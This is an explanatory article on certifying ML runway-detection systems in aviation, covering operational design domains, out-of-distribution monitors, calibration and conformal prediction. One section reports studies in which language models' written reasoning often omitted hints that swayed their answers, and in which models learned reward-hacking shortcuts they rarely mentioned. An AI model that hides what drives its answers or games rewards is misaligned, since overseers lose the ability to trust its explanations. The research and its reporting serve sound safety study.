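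An earlier example shows how this habit can favour the wrong method. *Taking a PEEK into YOLOv5 for Satellite Component Recognition* (2023) preferred one kind of map to another because its colours were concentrated more on the satellite and less on the Earth behind it. But if the network was responding to the Earth, the messier map was more accurate, and the tidier one hid a weakness that an engineer would want to know about.

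Scoring metrics can make the same mistake. A metric that rewards heat inside the runway's outline will give a low score to an accurate overlay of a network that relies on the road. Because the metric tests the network and the explanation together, a low score doesn't show which is at fault. One way to separate them is a counterfactual edit, such as painting over the road to see whether the runway marks disappear. *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses such edits on aerial wildlife images.

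### Assistants that explain themselves in words

A cockpit assistant built on a language model might recommend diverting to another airport and give its reasons in fluent sentences. Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They produce this text in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it includes whatever determined the answer, so it is not a log like Mallard's.

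Researchers test whether a model explains its answers accurately by adding something that could influence an answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, they concluded that the hint had influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

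Researchers trained models in artificial settings where a shortcut earned a reward without solving the task. The models learned to use the shortcut in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Later in 2025 the evaluation organisation METR argued that such figures make written reasoning look less informative than it is, because a simple hint can influence an answer without the model working through any steps. When METR used hints that a model could exploit only by working through several steps, the written reasoning almost always revealed the hint.

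This suggests that if a cockpit assistant's recommendation depends on a landing-distance calculation that the model has to write out, the text is likely to show it. But if the captain has mentioned preferring a certain airport, that remark could influence the recommendation while the stated reasons cover only fuel and weather. The models in these experiments date from early to mid-2025 and have since been replaced, so the percentages do not transfer to current products. An applicant can still use the same method by removing the captain's remark, running the scenario again, and checking whether the recommendation changes. If it does, and the original reasons never mentioned the remark, the explanation was inaccurate.

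## How can a system detect conditions it was not designed for?

The first half of NIST's knowledge limits principle restricts a system to the conditions it was designed for. For the runway finder, engineers have to specify those conditions precisely in an operational design domain (ODD), and the aircraft needs a runtime monitor to check in flight whether they still hold. Engineers now have workable methods for writing an ODD, but monitors are much less mature. In a recent trial on runway pictures, three monitors together missed about half the errors and still rejected many correct answers.

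### Writing an ODD and tracing it to the OD

EASA asks applicants to trace ODD parameters to OD parameters where applicable, but it does not prescribe a format. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose a table format adapted from an international standard for automated road vehicles. Each row lists one condition with its range and unit, and marks it as included or excluded. The ODD table adds columns for each parameter's distribution and the sensor that measures it.

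To get from the OD to the ODD, the developers:

1. go through the OD row by row and keep the conditions that matter to the learned part;
2. convert each condition into something the model's inputs can show;
3. add the characteristics of the sensors, such as resolution and noise;
4. add anything else that affects whether the model can learn the task, using experts, standards and existing datasets;
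5. have independent experts check the result.

Werner and colleagues tried this on a collision-avoidance system. Its OD gives the altitude of each aircraft, from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The network that recommends climbing or descending needs only the difference between the two altitudes, so the ODD gives that instead. The ODD limits this difference to 10,000 feet because that is the largest gap two aircraft can close in the 60 seconds it covers, if each climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet a minute.

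For runway detection, *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen et al., 2024) converts weather into contrast and brightness, and the aircraft's position into the runway's position in the image. This can reveal problems that are not visible in the OD, such as how few pixels a distant runway covers.

The table below applies the format to the runway finder. The distance and glide angle ranges come from *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public collection of runway images. The other entries are illustrative.

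| Condition in the OD | Parameter in the ODD | Range | Expected distribution | Source in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to land | Distance to the threshold | 280 to 6,000 m | Even | Satellite navigation |
| Approach to land | Glide angle | 1.8 to 5.2° | Mostly near 3° | Satellite navigation, altimeter |
| Daylight | Height of the sun | 10 to 60° | As at the airports served | Clock and position |
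| Visibility above 5 km | Contrast of the picture | Above a set minimum | Mostly high | Camera |
| Paved runways | Surface and markings | Paved, with threshold stripes | By number of landings | Airport database |
| None | Camera state | Clean lens, in focus, low noise | Mostly good | Camera self-test |

The last row has no counterpart in the OD because it describes the equipment, not the flight. Werner and colleagues put such conditions in a separate group called operating parameters.

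Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their table format cannot make one range depend on another. Bougacha and colleagues, for example, allow the aircraft to bank by up to 30 degrees in the outermost part of the approach but only 10 degrees in the last 2,500 metres. The table would have to list 30 degrees throughout, so an aircraft banked at 25 degrees, 500 metres from the runway, would pass the check although it is outside the operational design domain.

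The format also treats any condition missing from the table as irrelevant, and developers have to validate that assumption. Werner and colleagues compared one of their ODDs, which had 16 parameters, with an earlier six-parameter ODD for a similar collision-avoidance network. The earlier ODD did not specify the type of the other aircraft, so helicopters could enter the training data, and a monitor built from that ODD would not react to one in flight.

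Their own tables also have gaps. They give distributions only for parameters with a single fixed value and postpone the rest until data have been collected. But a distribution derived from the collected data cannot be used to check whether those data are representative. Following earlier research, they also set the pilot's reaction time to 0 seconds. Taken literally, this puts every flight with a human pilot outside the ODD.

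Developers may have to narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to suit the model. Cappi and colleagues limited theirs to positions from which the aircraft could be approaching only one runway, since an object detector alone can hardly choose between parallel runways. They point out that developers must report such a restriction to the engineers responsible for the whole system. This restriction matters a great deal because airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues. They extended the ODD to include those airports.

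### Why range checks are not enough

Suppose engineers divide each of the table's six parameters into five bands, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. If they take one picture from each of 10,000 approaches, at least 5,625 combinations will have no example. If each approach is equally likely to match any combination, the expected number without an example rises to about 8,200, because some combinations occur more than once. Real approaches cluster around a three-degree glide angle in good weather, which leaves even more gaps.

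Filming the whole approach helps because the aircraft passes through all five distance bands. The other parameters still make 3,125 combinations, and successive images of the same runway add little variety. Two more parameters, such as paint wear and surface water, would raise the original total to 390,625 combinations, more than three times the roughly 110,000 images in LARD 2.0. A monitor that checks each parameter's range separately would accept all of these combinations.

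Some combinations cannot occur, and engineers do not need an example of each one that can. They could aim to cover every pair of bands from two different parameters, of which there are only 375 (15 pairs of parameters with 25 pairs of bands each). But if the network fails only when a low sun, a wet surface and worn paint occur together, covering every pair may not reveal the failure.

Ranges also leave out how often each condition occurs, and a change in those frequencies can make test results misleading. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA, therefore requires a statistical definition of the domain in which a system will work. Suppose the runway finder in the earlier example of the far-north airline fails on 20% of pictures with a low sun and 1% of the others. Its error rate would be about 2%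 in a test where 5% of the pictures have a low sun, but about 16% at the airline if 80% of the pictures there do.

An image can also meet every condition in the operational design domain (ODD) and still look unlike the training data. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same approaches with five image sources, including satellite maps and flight simulators. A network trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on the other four sources. The airports, angles and distances all came from one ODD, which had no parameter for ground texture or how a simulator draws a runway. Training on all five sources gave the best average result.

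### How complete is the data?

From May 2022 to May 2024, the French testing laboratory LNE and the companies Airbus Protect and Numalis looked for practical ways to answer this question in EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project. Their closing presentation, which EASA (2024) published without endorsing its conclusions, defines a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and representative if its key characteristics have a distribution similar to that of the real inputs.

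A representative collection of pictures for the runway finder would consist mostly of three-degree approaches in good light, but a complete one would need many pictures of rare conditions, making those conditions far more common in the data than in service. The project noted this conflict but did not settle how to balance the two aims.

The partners found more than 80 assessment methods and selected about 20 for testing. Most were not ready to use, and each combination of task and dataset needed its own assessment. One of the more useful methods searches for the broadest combinations of conditions that lack examples. For the runway finder, it might report "low sun with worn paint, whatever the other conditions", which is more informative to an engineer than a list of 625 separate gaps. The method works best with a few parameters that have distinct categories, and the result depends on how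 many examples count as enough.

The size of a dataset can be misleading, as a system that finds damage on aircraft from photographs showed. Its developers had enlarged the dataset with altered copies of its pictures. One method showed that the copies made the data denser but reduced the area it covered, and another showed that the network had learned nothing from them. The data was also very uneven, with 3,659 training pictures of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes. The test set had just three pictures of lightning strikes, and no monitor could make up for so few.

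### Outside the ODD or outside the training data?

An out-of-distribution input, one unlike the data used for training and testing, may be inside or outside the ODD. The runway finder could meet all four combinations:

| | Like the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | A clear approach to an ordinary runway | A permitted approach over snowy fields, when every training picture shows green ones |
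| **Outside the ODD** | An approach slightly steeper than the limit | Open water at night |

The snowy fields are a gap in the data, which the developers can fill by collecting more pictures. A slightly steep approach is harder to detect from the picture because it may look normal, but the aircraft's navigation data would show it immediately.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the first version of LARD, about 64%, were inside the ODD they specified for it. Many forbidden approaches would have been familiar inputs to a network trained on the full set. The researchers removed the images outside the ODD before training.

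Removing pictures taken outside the ODD from the training data does not teach a network to reject such pictures. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector to mark only runways for which the aircraft was inside the ODD. In the test pictures, it still correctly marked 4,632 of 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside. A second detector, trained to mark those runways too, found 7,808. Werner and colleagues also allow an ODD to be wider than the OD, because more varied training can make a model more stable. Pictures from just beyond the operating limits can therefore be useful in training, as long as something other than the network enforces the limits.

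Dario and colleagues add another region, the model's scope, which contains the inputs for which the network's output is correct. Because a network can classify an unfamiliar picture correctly and a familiar one incorrectly, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would reject some correct answers and miss some errors.

### How out-of-distribution detectors work

Most detectors calculate a score for each image, but they differ in what the score measures. Engineers record the scores of familiar images and choose a threshold that most of them pass. In flight, the detector rejects any image that fails the threshold.

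The simplest detection methods use the network's own confidence and reject a picture when it is low. This takes almost no extra computation, but the network can also be highly confident about an unfamiliar picture. Suppose it adds up the evidence for a runway into a number s and converts it to a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An ordinary runway gives s = 2 and a confidence of 0.88. If a motorway has sharper white edges that double s to 4, the confidence rises to 0.98, so any threshold that accepts the runway also accepts the motorway.

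Other detectors measure distance in the network's feature space. As it processes a picture, a network produces lists of internal numbers called features. Engineers record these features for the training pictures and calculate their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. For a new picture with features z, one common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is

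d = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ].

This can catch combinations that range checks miss. For example, two features might each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A picture with the values (2, 2) would have a distance of about 2, while one with (2, −2) would have a distance of about 9, even though neither value is extreme by itself. Other versions measure the distance to the nearest training pictures, or draw boxes around groups of familiar features and reject anything outside them.

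The weakness of all these versions is that the network keeps only the information that helped in training. If it learned to recognise runways by two long converging edges, a canal may produce almost the same features as a runway. The network then discards whatever makes the canal different before the detector measures the distance.

A detector can use a separate density model, which learns how probable each kind of picture is, and reject pictures with a low probability density. But the density can be higher for unfamiliar pictures than for familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that several models trained on small photographs of everyday objects gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers. Smooth, simple pictures can get high densities because their pixels are easy to predict.

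*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) tried a related method in a prototype for automatic taxiing. An encoder compresses each picture into a list of numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, which roughly follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The monitor then calculates

conf(z) = ( Π exp(−½ zᵢ²) )^(1/κ),

where Π multiplies the terms for all the numbers and κ scales the result. It ran in real time and could flag unusual pictures. But suppose there are 100 numbers and κ is also 100. The squares average 1 on familiar pictures, so a typical one scores e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. A picture that the encoder turned into 100 zeros would get the highest possible score, 1, although hardly any familiar picture comes close to that. If the encoder treated a blank wall of fog in this way, the monitor would rate it as more familiar than any runway.

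Detectors based on reconstruction error use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. It learns to rebuild the training pictures, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar input. The difference is usually averaged over the whole picture, which can hide small objects. A vehicle on the runway that covers 20 by 20 pixels takes up 0.04% of a 1,024 by 1,024 picture, so failing to rebuild it barely changes the average. A dark or foggy picture may also be easy to rebuild because it contains little detail.

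Even so, reconstruction error can work well for conditions that alter the whole camera image. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) used it in a simulation of an aircraft taxiing by camera in darkness or with motion blur. The system braked to a stop when the monitor raised an alarm. More than 80% of the runs it stopped would otherwise have failed.

### Results on runway images

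Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on a small runway detector. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 others. A picture counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, marked something else, or drew a box that matched the true one too loosely.

The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude but not the weather, which LARD does not record. The image-statistics monitor measured brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are), and rejected pictures whose values were extreme compared with the training set. The feature monitor drew boxes around the features of correct detections. Dario and colleagues also altered the test pictures to imitate fog, blur, noise and other problems. The table shows rates calculated from their figures for the two monitors they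 tested on those pictures.

| Test pictures | Pictures with an error | Image statistics: errors caught | Image statistics: correct answers rejected | Features: errors caught | Features: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
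| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

A monitor that rejected 19% of all pictures at random would also catch about 19% of the errors. On unaltered pictures, the image-statistics monitor did barely better than chance. It was good at detecting heavy fog and noise, but it rejected right and wrong answers alike. The feature monitor did about twice as well as chance on unaltered pictures. In heavy noise it did worse than chance, possibly because the noise also disturbed the features it checked.

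The ODD monitor caught 23% of the errors on unaltered pictures and rejected 20% of the correct answers. The monitor is supposed to reject a picture taken outside the ODD even if the network is right, so these figures are a less serious criticism than they seem.

The three monitors together caught 48% of the errors but rejected 39% of the correct answers. Of the answers that remained, 18% still had an error, compared with 20% without any monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these do not yet leave a system available often enough for safety-critical use. They used a small network and deliberately simple monitors, so better designs may perform considerably better.

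The results also suggest that the training data was incomplete. Dario and colleagues give the example of a 1% cut-off for the image statistics. With that cut-off at both ends of all four scales, the monitor would reject at most 8% of pictures like those in the training set, but it rejected 19% of the unaltered test pictures. About a fifth of those pictures were outside the permitted approach positions, which may explain part of the difference. The rest is probably because 22 runways can show only a little of the variety among runways.

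### Monitoring a taxiing aircraft

Engineers can study these limits by simulating how a system behaves over time instead of testing it on one picture at a time. For *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing gave researchers at Berkeley a version of TaxiNet, the camera-based taxiing system described earlier, without telling them which pictures it had learned from. The researchers simulated 30 seconds of taxiing under many combinations of conditions, including cloud and starting position, and checked whether the aircraft stayed within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Such tests can find conditions that a network handles badly even if the testers don't know what is in its training data. The developers can then exclude those conditions from the ODD or collect more pictures of them.

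*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) adds to TaxiNet a monitor that checks the network's internal values for patterns associated with an error of more than one metre in position or five degrees in heading. The system aborts only after a set number of consecutive checks fail. If false alarms occurred independently on 5% of pictures, the chance of three given pictures all causing one would be about 1 in 8,000. But successive pictures show nearly the same scene, so whatever causes one false alarm is likely to cause the next. For the same reason, a monitor that misses a problem in one picture may keep missing it.

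### What no detector can learn

Better detectors will reduce these errors, but Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that there is a theoretical limit. If the unknown inputs can be anything, no algorithm that learns only from familiar examples is guaranteed to get close to the best possible detector, however many examples it has.

A simple case shows why. Suppose 10% of the runway finder's familiar pictures show a snowy runway, and half of all the pictures it will receive in service are unknown. Consider two possible worlds:

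- In world A, none of the unknown pictures looks like a snowy runway. The best detector accepts snowy pictures and makes no errors.
- In world B, every unknown picture shows a frozen canal that looks exactly like a snowy runway. The best detector rejects snowy pictures. It wrongly rejects 10% of the familiar half, an error rate of 5%.

The training pictures are the same in both worlds, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them. A detector that accepts snowy pictures has an error rate of 50% in world B, and one that rejects them has an error rate of 5% in world A, where 0% was possible. The best compromise is to accept one in ten snowy pictures at random, which is still 4.5 percentage points worse than the best detector in each world. More pictures of runways would not reduce that gap.

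Fang and colleagues also found that detection is learnable under conditions that restrict the possible distributions of familiar and unknown inputs, for instance by ruling out overlap between them. In practice, a developer can restrict the unknowns by listing specific hazards, such as fog, darkness, a dirty lens, motorways and canals, and testing the detector on each. If it catches all of 300 independent, representative pictures of fog, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of such pictures. An authority can assess this evidence, but the evidence does not cover unlisted hazards.

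Another sensor can distinguish conditions that no amount of image data could separate. A frozen canal and a snowy runway may look identical to the camera, but they are in different places. An ODD monitor that compares the aircraft's position with an airport database could reject the canal without examining the image.

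## When is a system confident enough to answer?

Even within its operational design domain, a runway finder will sometimes give a doubtful answer. The second half of NIST's knowledge limits principle requires a system to answer only when it has sufficient confidence. EASA asks applicants to monitor confidence against a specified level, which they choose themselves. An applicant therefore has to explain what the confidence score means and why the chosen level is high enough.

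### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Among all the frames that a calibrated runway finder scores at 0.9, nine in ten have correct marks. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort test frames into bands by confidence, compare each band's average confidence with its share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

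ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | right_b − conf_b |

Here n_b is the number of frames in band b, N is the total number of frames, and right_b and conf_b are the share of correct answers and the average confidence in band b. The table shows an invented test of 10,000 frames.

| Confidence | Frames | Average confidence | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 8,000 | 0.98 | 8 | 99.9% |
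| 0.80 to 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.90 | 45 | 97.0% |
| Below 0.80 | 500 | 0.60 | 100 | 80.0% |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.019 + 0.15 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 0.036. This runway finder is underconfident, because its accuracy in every band is higher than its average confidence score. An overconfident system could have the same ECE, because the formula uses only the size of each gap and not its direction. The ECE also depends on how many bands the engineer uses.

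A useless score can also have a low ECE. If the runway finder gave every frame a confidence of 0.9847, which is its overall share of right answers, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the score to tell good frames from bad ones. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a weather forecast that gives the same chance of rain every day of the year. The paper therefore also measures sharpness, which is how narrow the stated uncertainty is.

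Much of the concern about calibration goes back to Guo and colleagues, who found in 2017 that the deep image classifiers of the time were far more overconfident than the small networks of the 1990s. One network with 110 layers had an ECE of about 17% on a standard set of small photographs. They reduced this to about 1% with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number, T, before converting them to confidence. In the earlier example of a motorway that resembles a runway, a raw score of 4 gave a confidence of 0.98. Setting T to 2 reduces the score to 2 and the confidence to 0.88. Engineers choose T using pictures held out from training. Dividing by T doesn't change the order of a picture's scores, so the network's answer stays the same.

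Those figures describe old classifiers. Minderer and colleagues reported in 2021 that several newer designs were much better calibrated without correction, so an applicant has to measure each network's calibration rather than assume it is overconfident. Detectors still need this check. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector's confidence score as unreliable, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

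A position estimate is calibrated if a region meant to contain the true point 95% of the time does so. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026), a study led by Airbus, tested this on detectors that locate people's joints in photographs. One recent detector, YOLO26-Pose, includes its own uncertainty estimate. In the smallest version, the typical error it predicted differed from the actual one by 39% on average. A replacement for this estimate, developed in the study, reduced the difference to 3%. Calibration was also worse for small objects than for large ones, which matters on an approach because the runway is small in the picture at first. Giving small objects more weight in training narrowed the gap.

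### Noise and missing data

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it would not. Haze that blurs the edges of a runway causes aleatoric uncertainty. If a network trained only on paved runways receives a picture of a grass strip, the uncertainty is epistemic. Boggs makes much the same distinction between a blurred bird and an unfamiliar species.

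One way to tell them apart is to train several networks on the same task and compare their answers. Suppose five networks each estimate the horizontal position of a runway corner and the standard deviation of their error. The combined variance is the average of the five estimated variances plus the variance of the five position estimates.

| Picture | Five answers, in pixels | Standard deviation each network gives | Combined standard deviation |
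|---|---|---|---|
| Runway in haze | 99, 100, 100, 100, 101 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Grass strip | 80, 95, 100, 110, 115 | 1 | 12.3 |

Any one of these networks would give an answer for the grass strip with high confidence, so the problem shows only when their answers disagree. But networks trained on the same pictures can also make the same mistake, and comparing their answers would then not reveal it. Zouzou and colleagues also point out that training several networks takes a lot of computation.

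Klushyn and colleagues use a single network and do not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They add small layers to a finished runway detector to estimate the size and direction of the likely error at each runway corner. The layers do not change the detector's answers, so an applicant for certification does not have to validate the detector again. However, the layers learn from the detector's errors on familiar pictures. In a test on a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas airport, in conditions unlike the training data, the system failed in several frames, and its stated uncertainty did not consistently reveal the failures.

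Such a failure can spread, because aircraft combine position estimates from several sensors and give the most weight to those with the smallest reported variance. Suppose the camera system reports a standard deviation of 2 metres and the other sensors combined have one of 5 metres. The camera gets 25/(25 + 4), or 86%, of the weight. If its estimate is 40 metres off and the other sensors are exactly right, the combined position is about 34 metres off, unless another check rejects the camera's estimate first. A confidence threshold therefore cannot replace the monitors that check for conditions outside the design domain.

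### Withholding the least confident answers

Researchers use the term selective prediction for a system that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it answers. The 10,000 frames in the first table give three possible policies:

| Policy | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Errors among answers given | Right answers withheld |
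|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 153 | 1.53% | 0 |
| Answer at 0.80 or more | 95% | 53 | 0.56% | 400 |
| Answer at 0.95 or more | 80% | 8 | 0.10% | 1,855 |

The first threshold stops 100 errors but also blocks 400 right answers, or four for each error stopped. Raising it to 0.95 stops another 45 errors but blocks 1,455 more right answers, or about 32 for each error. Dario and colleagues call the stopped errors the "safety gain", the errors that still get through the "residual hazard", and the lost right answers the "availability cost". Whether losing 32 right answers to stop one error is acceptable depends on what takes over when the system abstains.

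Selective prediction works even if the scores are badly calibrated, because it uses only their order. If a software change halved every score, a threshold of 0.40 would select the same frames as 0.80 did before. An engineer needs calibrated scores only to read the threshold as a probability. In this example, an engineer who set it at 0.95 to be right 95% of the time would withhold far more answers than necessary, because the system is already right 98.47% of the time when it answers every frame.

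Developers often choose thresholds for reasons unrelated to safety. Dario and colleagues set theirs at 0.695 because it gave their runway detector the best F1 score, a common measure that penalizes false marks and missed runways equally. This is reasonable for research on monitors, but an airliner following a false mark is usually in more danger than one whose display has gone blank.

A blank display is also ambiguous. Runway detectors delete any mark below the confidence threshold, so the pilot sees the same thing whether the detector found no runway or found one with a confidence of 0.6. NIST's bird guide gives a different message in each case. A runway detector would need an extra output to do the same.

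Klushyn and colleagues apply the idea to individual points, discarding corners with a large stated uncertainty. In photographs of people, this removed about one joint in six. A runway has only four corners, so losing even one matters. Zouzou and colleagues consider a position estimate unreliable with fewer than three corners, and with only three, there is no spare corner for checking whether they are consistent with one another.

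### A margin with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range wide enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability. For the runway finder, the method works as follows:

1. Collect n calibration frames that the network did not see in training and for which the true position of the runway is known.
2. Give each frame a score for how wrong the network was, such as the number of pixels by which the runway extends beyond the predicted box on its worst side.
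3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cut-off, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and α is the allowed error rate.
4. Widen every later box by that number of pixels on each side.

The guarantee follows from how a new frame's score ranks alongside the n calibration scores. If the new frame comes from the same source as the calibration frames, so that every order of the n + 1 scores is equally likely (a property called exchangeability), the new score has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to n + 1. The widened box contains the runway if the new score is no larger than the cut-off, which means that its rank is k or lower. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties between scores can only raise this probability.

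With 999 calibration scores and an allowed error of 1%, k is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the cut-off is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 12 pixels, every box grows by 12 pixels on each side. A new frame's score exceeds the cut-off only if it is among the ten largest of the 1,000 scores, counting its own, which has a probability of 1%.

The argument doesn't depend on assumptions about the network or the distribution of its errors, which makes it attractive for certification. But the 1% error rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For 90% of such sets, the error rate in service would lie between about 0.5% and 1.6%. The 1% is also an average over conditions, so if frames with a low sun make up 1% of the total, the system could fail on all of them and still meet the 1% guarantee.

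The guarantee's weak point is its assumption of exchangeability. Calibration frames from clear approaches are a poor guide to errors in fog, and frames from 20 airports may be a poor guide to errors at a twenty-first. A very low allowed error rate also requires a lot of data. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the engineer needs at least 99,999 calibration scores. With fewer, k is larger than n, and only a box covering the whole picture would satisfy the guarantee.

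Zouzou and colleagues tried the method on two runway detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. In the landing system they describe, a second network looks for the runway's corners inside the detected box, so the box must contain the whole runway. The original detectors had average precision of 97% and 98% by the usual measure, but only about 1% when the researchers counted only boxes that contained the whole runway. Widening the boxes raised the latter figures to between 53% and 57%.

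They allowed an error of 30% and divided it equally among the four sides of the box, so each side could fail 7.5% of the time. This division is cautious because failures on different sides often occur together. The boxes contained the runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, above the required 70%. The average margin was between 7 and 12 pixels per side, on boxes typically about 190 to 200 pixels across. Using a single score for the worst side, as in the steps above, would avoid the division.

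The calculation worked on runway pictures in the experiment, but roughly one box in four still cut off part of the runway, an error rate far above what a certification authority would accept for landing. The guarantee also covers only boxes that the researchers could pair with a real runway. It does not cover cases where the detector misses the runway altogether, because the calculation can only widen an existing box.

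### How uncertain are the runway's corners?

Valentin and colleagues studied the next step, in which a network locates the four corners and other software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. Their network also gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. Training penalizes the network for errors that are large relative to the standard deviation it gave, and for standard deviations that are larger than necessary.

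With about 10,000 training pictures, three versions of the network had mean errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a conventional final stage. In the one version whose uncertainty estimates the researchers examined closely, the standard deviation was typically about one pixel. These estimates were slightly overconfident, and increasing every standard deviation by about 20% would have corrected this on the validation pictures.

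These results are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers cropped each picture to an area they already knew contained the whole runway, so the test leaves out the failure that Zouzou and colleagues studied. They also chose the validation pictures at random. Dario and colleagues, who used the same collection, kept all the pictures of each runway together because they are so alike that a random split leaks information from training into validation.

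The stated uncertainty also allows a consistency check. Four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation are six unknowns. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares the results with the network's estimates. If the stated uncertainty is right, the sum of the squared differences, each divided by its variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. This sum exceeds x with probability e^(−x/2), so a threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm per 1,000 frames.

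Small calibration errors can greatly increase the false alarm rate. If the real errors are 20% larger than stated, the same threshold gives about eight false alarms per 1,000 frames. At 30 frames a second, that is an average of one every four seconds instead of one every 33 seconds. Understating the uncertainty therefore causes too many false alarms, while overstating it lets faults through. Valentin and colleagues generally consider slight underconfidence safer, but this holds only for the error estimate itself, because underconfidence makes the check less sensitive.

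To test the check, the researchers simulated a fault in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position. No aircraft position fits corners placed this way, and the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. The check cannot catch errors that are consistent with one another. For example, if the network marks the corners of a parallel runway of the same size, all four fit perfectly and the aircraft lines up with the wrong runway.

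Safety requirements apply to the aircraft's position in metres, and good calibration in pixels does not guarantee good calibration in metres. *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (2024) compares the calibration and sharpness of three ways of converting pixel uncertainty into position uncertainty. Klushyn and colleagues found that their position estimates were less well calibrated than their corner estimates. At long range, small errors in the image grow in ways that their simplified calculation misses. The calculation also treats the camera's alignment as exact, but an alignment error of 0.1 degrees moves the estimated position by about 5 metres when the runway is 3 kilometres away. The network's uncertainty estimate does not account for this error.

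### How satellite navigation bounds its error

Satellite navigation already has a method for deciding when a position is good enough to use. The receiver continuously calculates a protection level, a distance that the actual position error should very rarely exceed. The type of approach determines an alert limit, the largest error that is still safe. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the crew may not use the guidance for that approach, even if the position happens to be accurate.

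One example is LPV-200, a satellite-guided approach on which the crew can descend to 200 feet before they need to see the runway. Its alert limits are 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically. If the position error exceeds either limit, a warning must reach the crew within about six seconds, and this may fail to happen on no more than about 2 approaches in 10 million. The receiver calculates the vertical protection level by multiplying the standard deviation of its vertical error by 5.33. A normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in 10 million times. If the standard deviation is above about 6.6 metres, the protection level exceeds the 35-metre limit and the crew cannot fly the approach.

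The error model for satellite navigation is easier to defend than a neural network's. Errors in satellite signals have a few physical causes, including satellite clocks, orbits, the atmosphere and reflections near the antenna, and engineers have measured them for decades. Ground stations at precisely known locations compare the signals they receive with what they should be receiving, and the system broadcasts corrections and error bounds to aircraft. Many errors affect only one satellite, so the receiver can find a faulty satellite by comparing it with the others.

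The model still has gaps. Klushyn and colleagues mention upper-atmosphere disturbances, jamming and false signals as continuing problems for landings in very low visibility. Engineers can name and study each of these threats, but no comparable list exists of what might make a network misplace a runway. The same network also estimates all four corners from a single picture.

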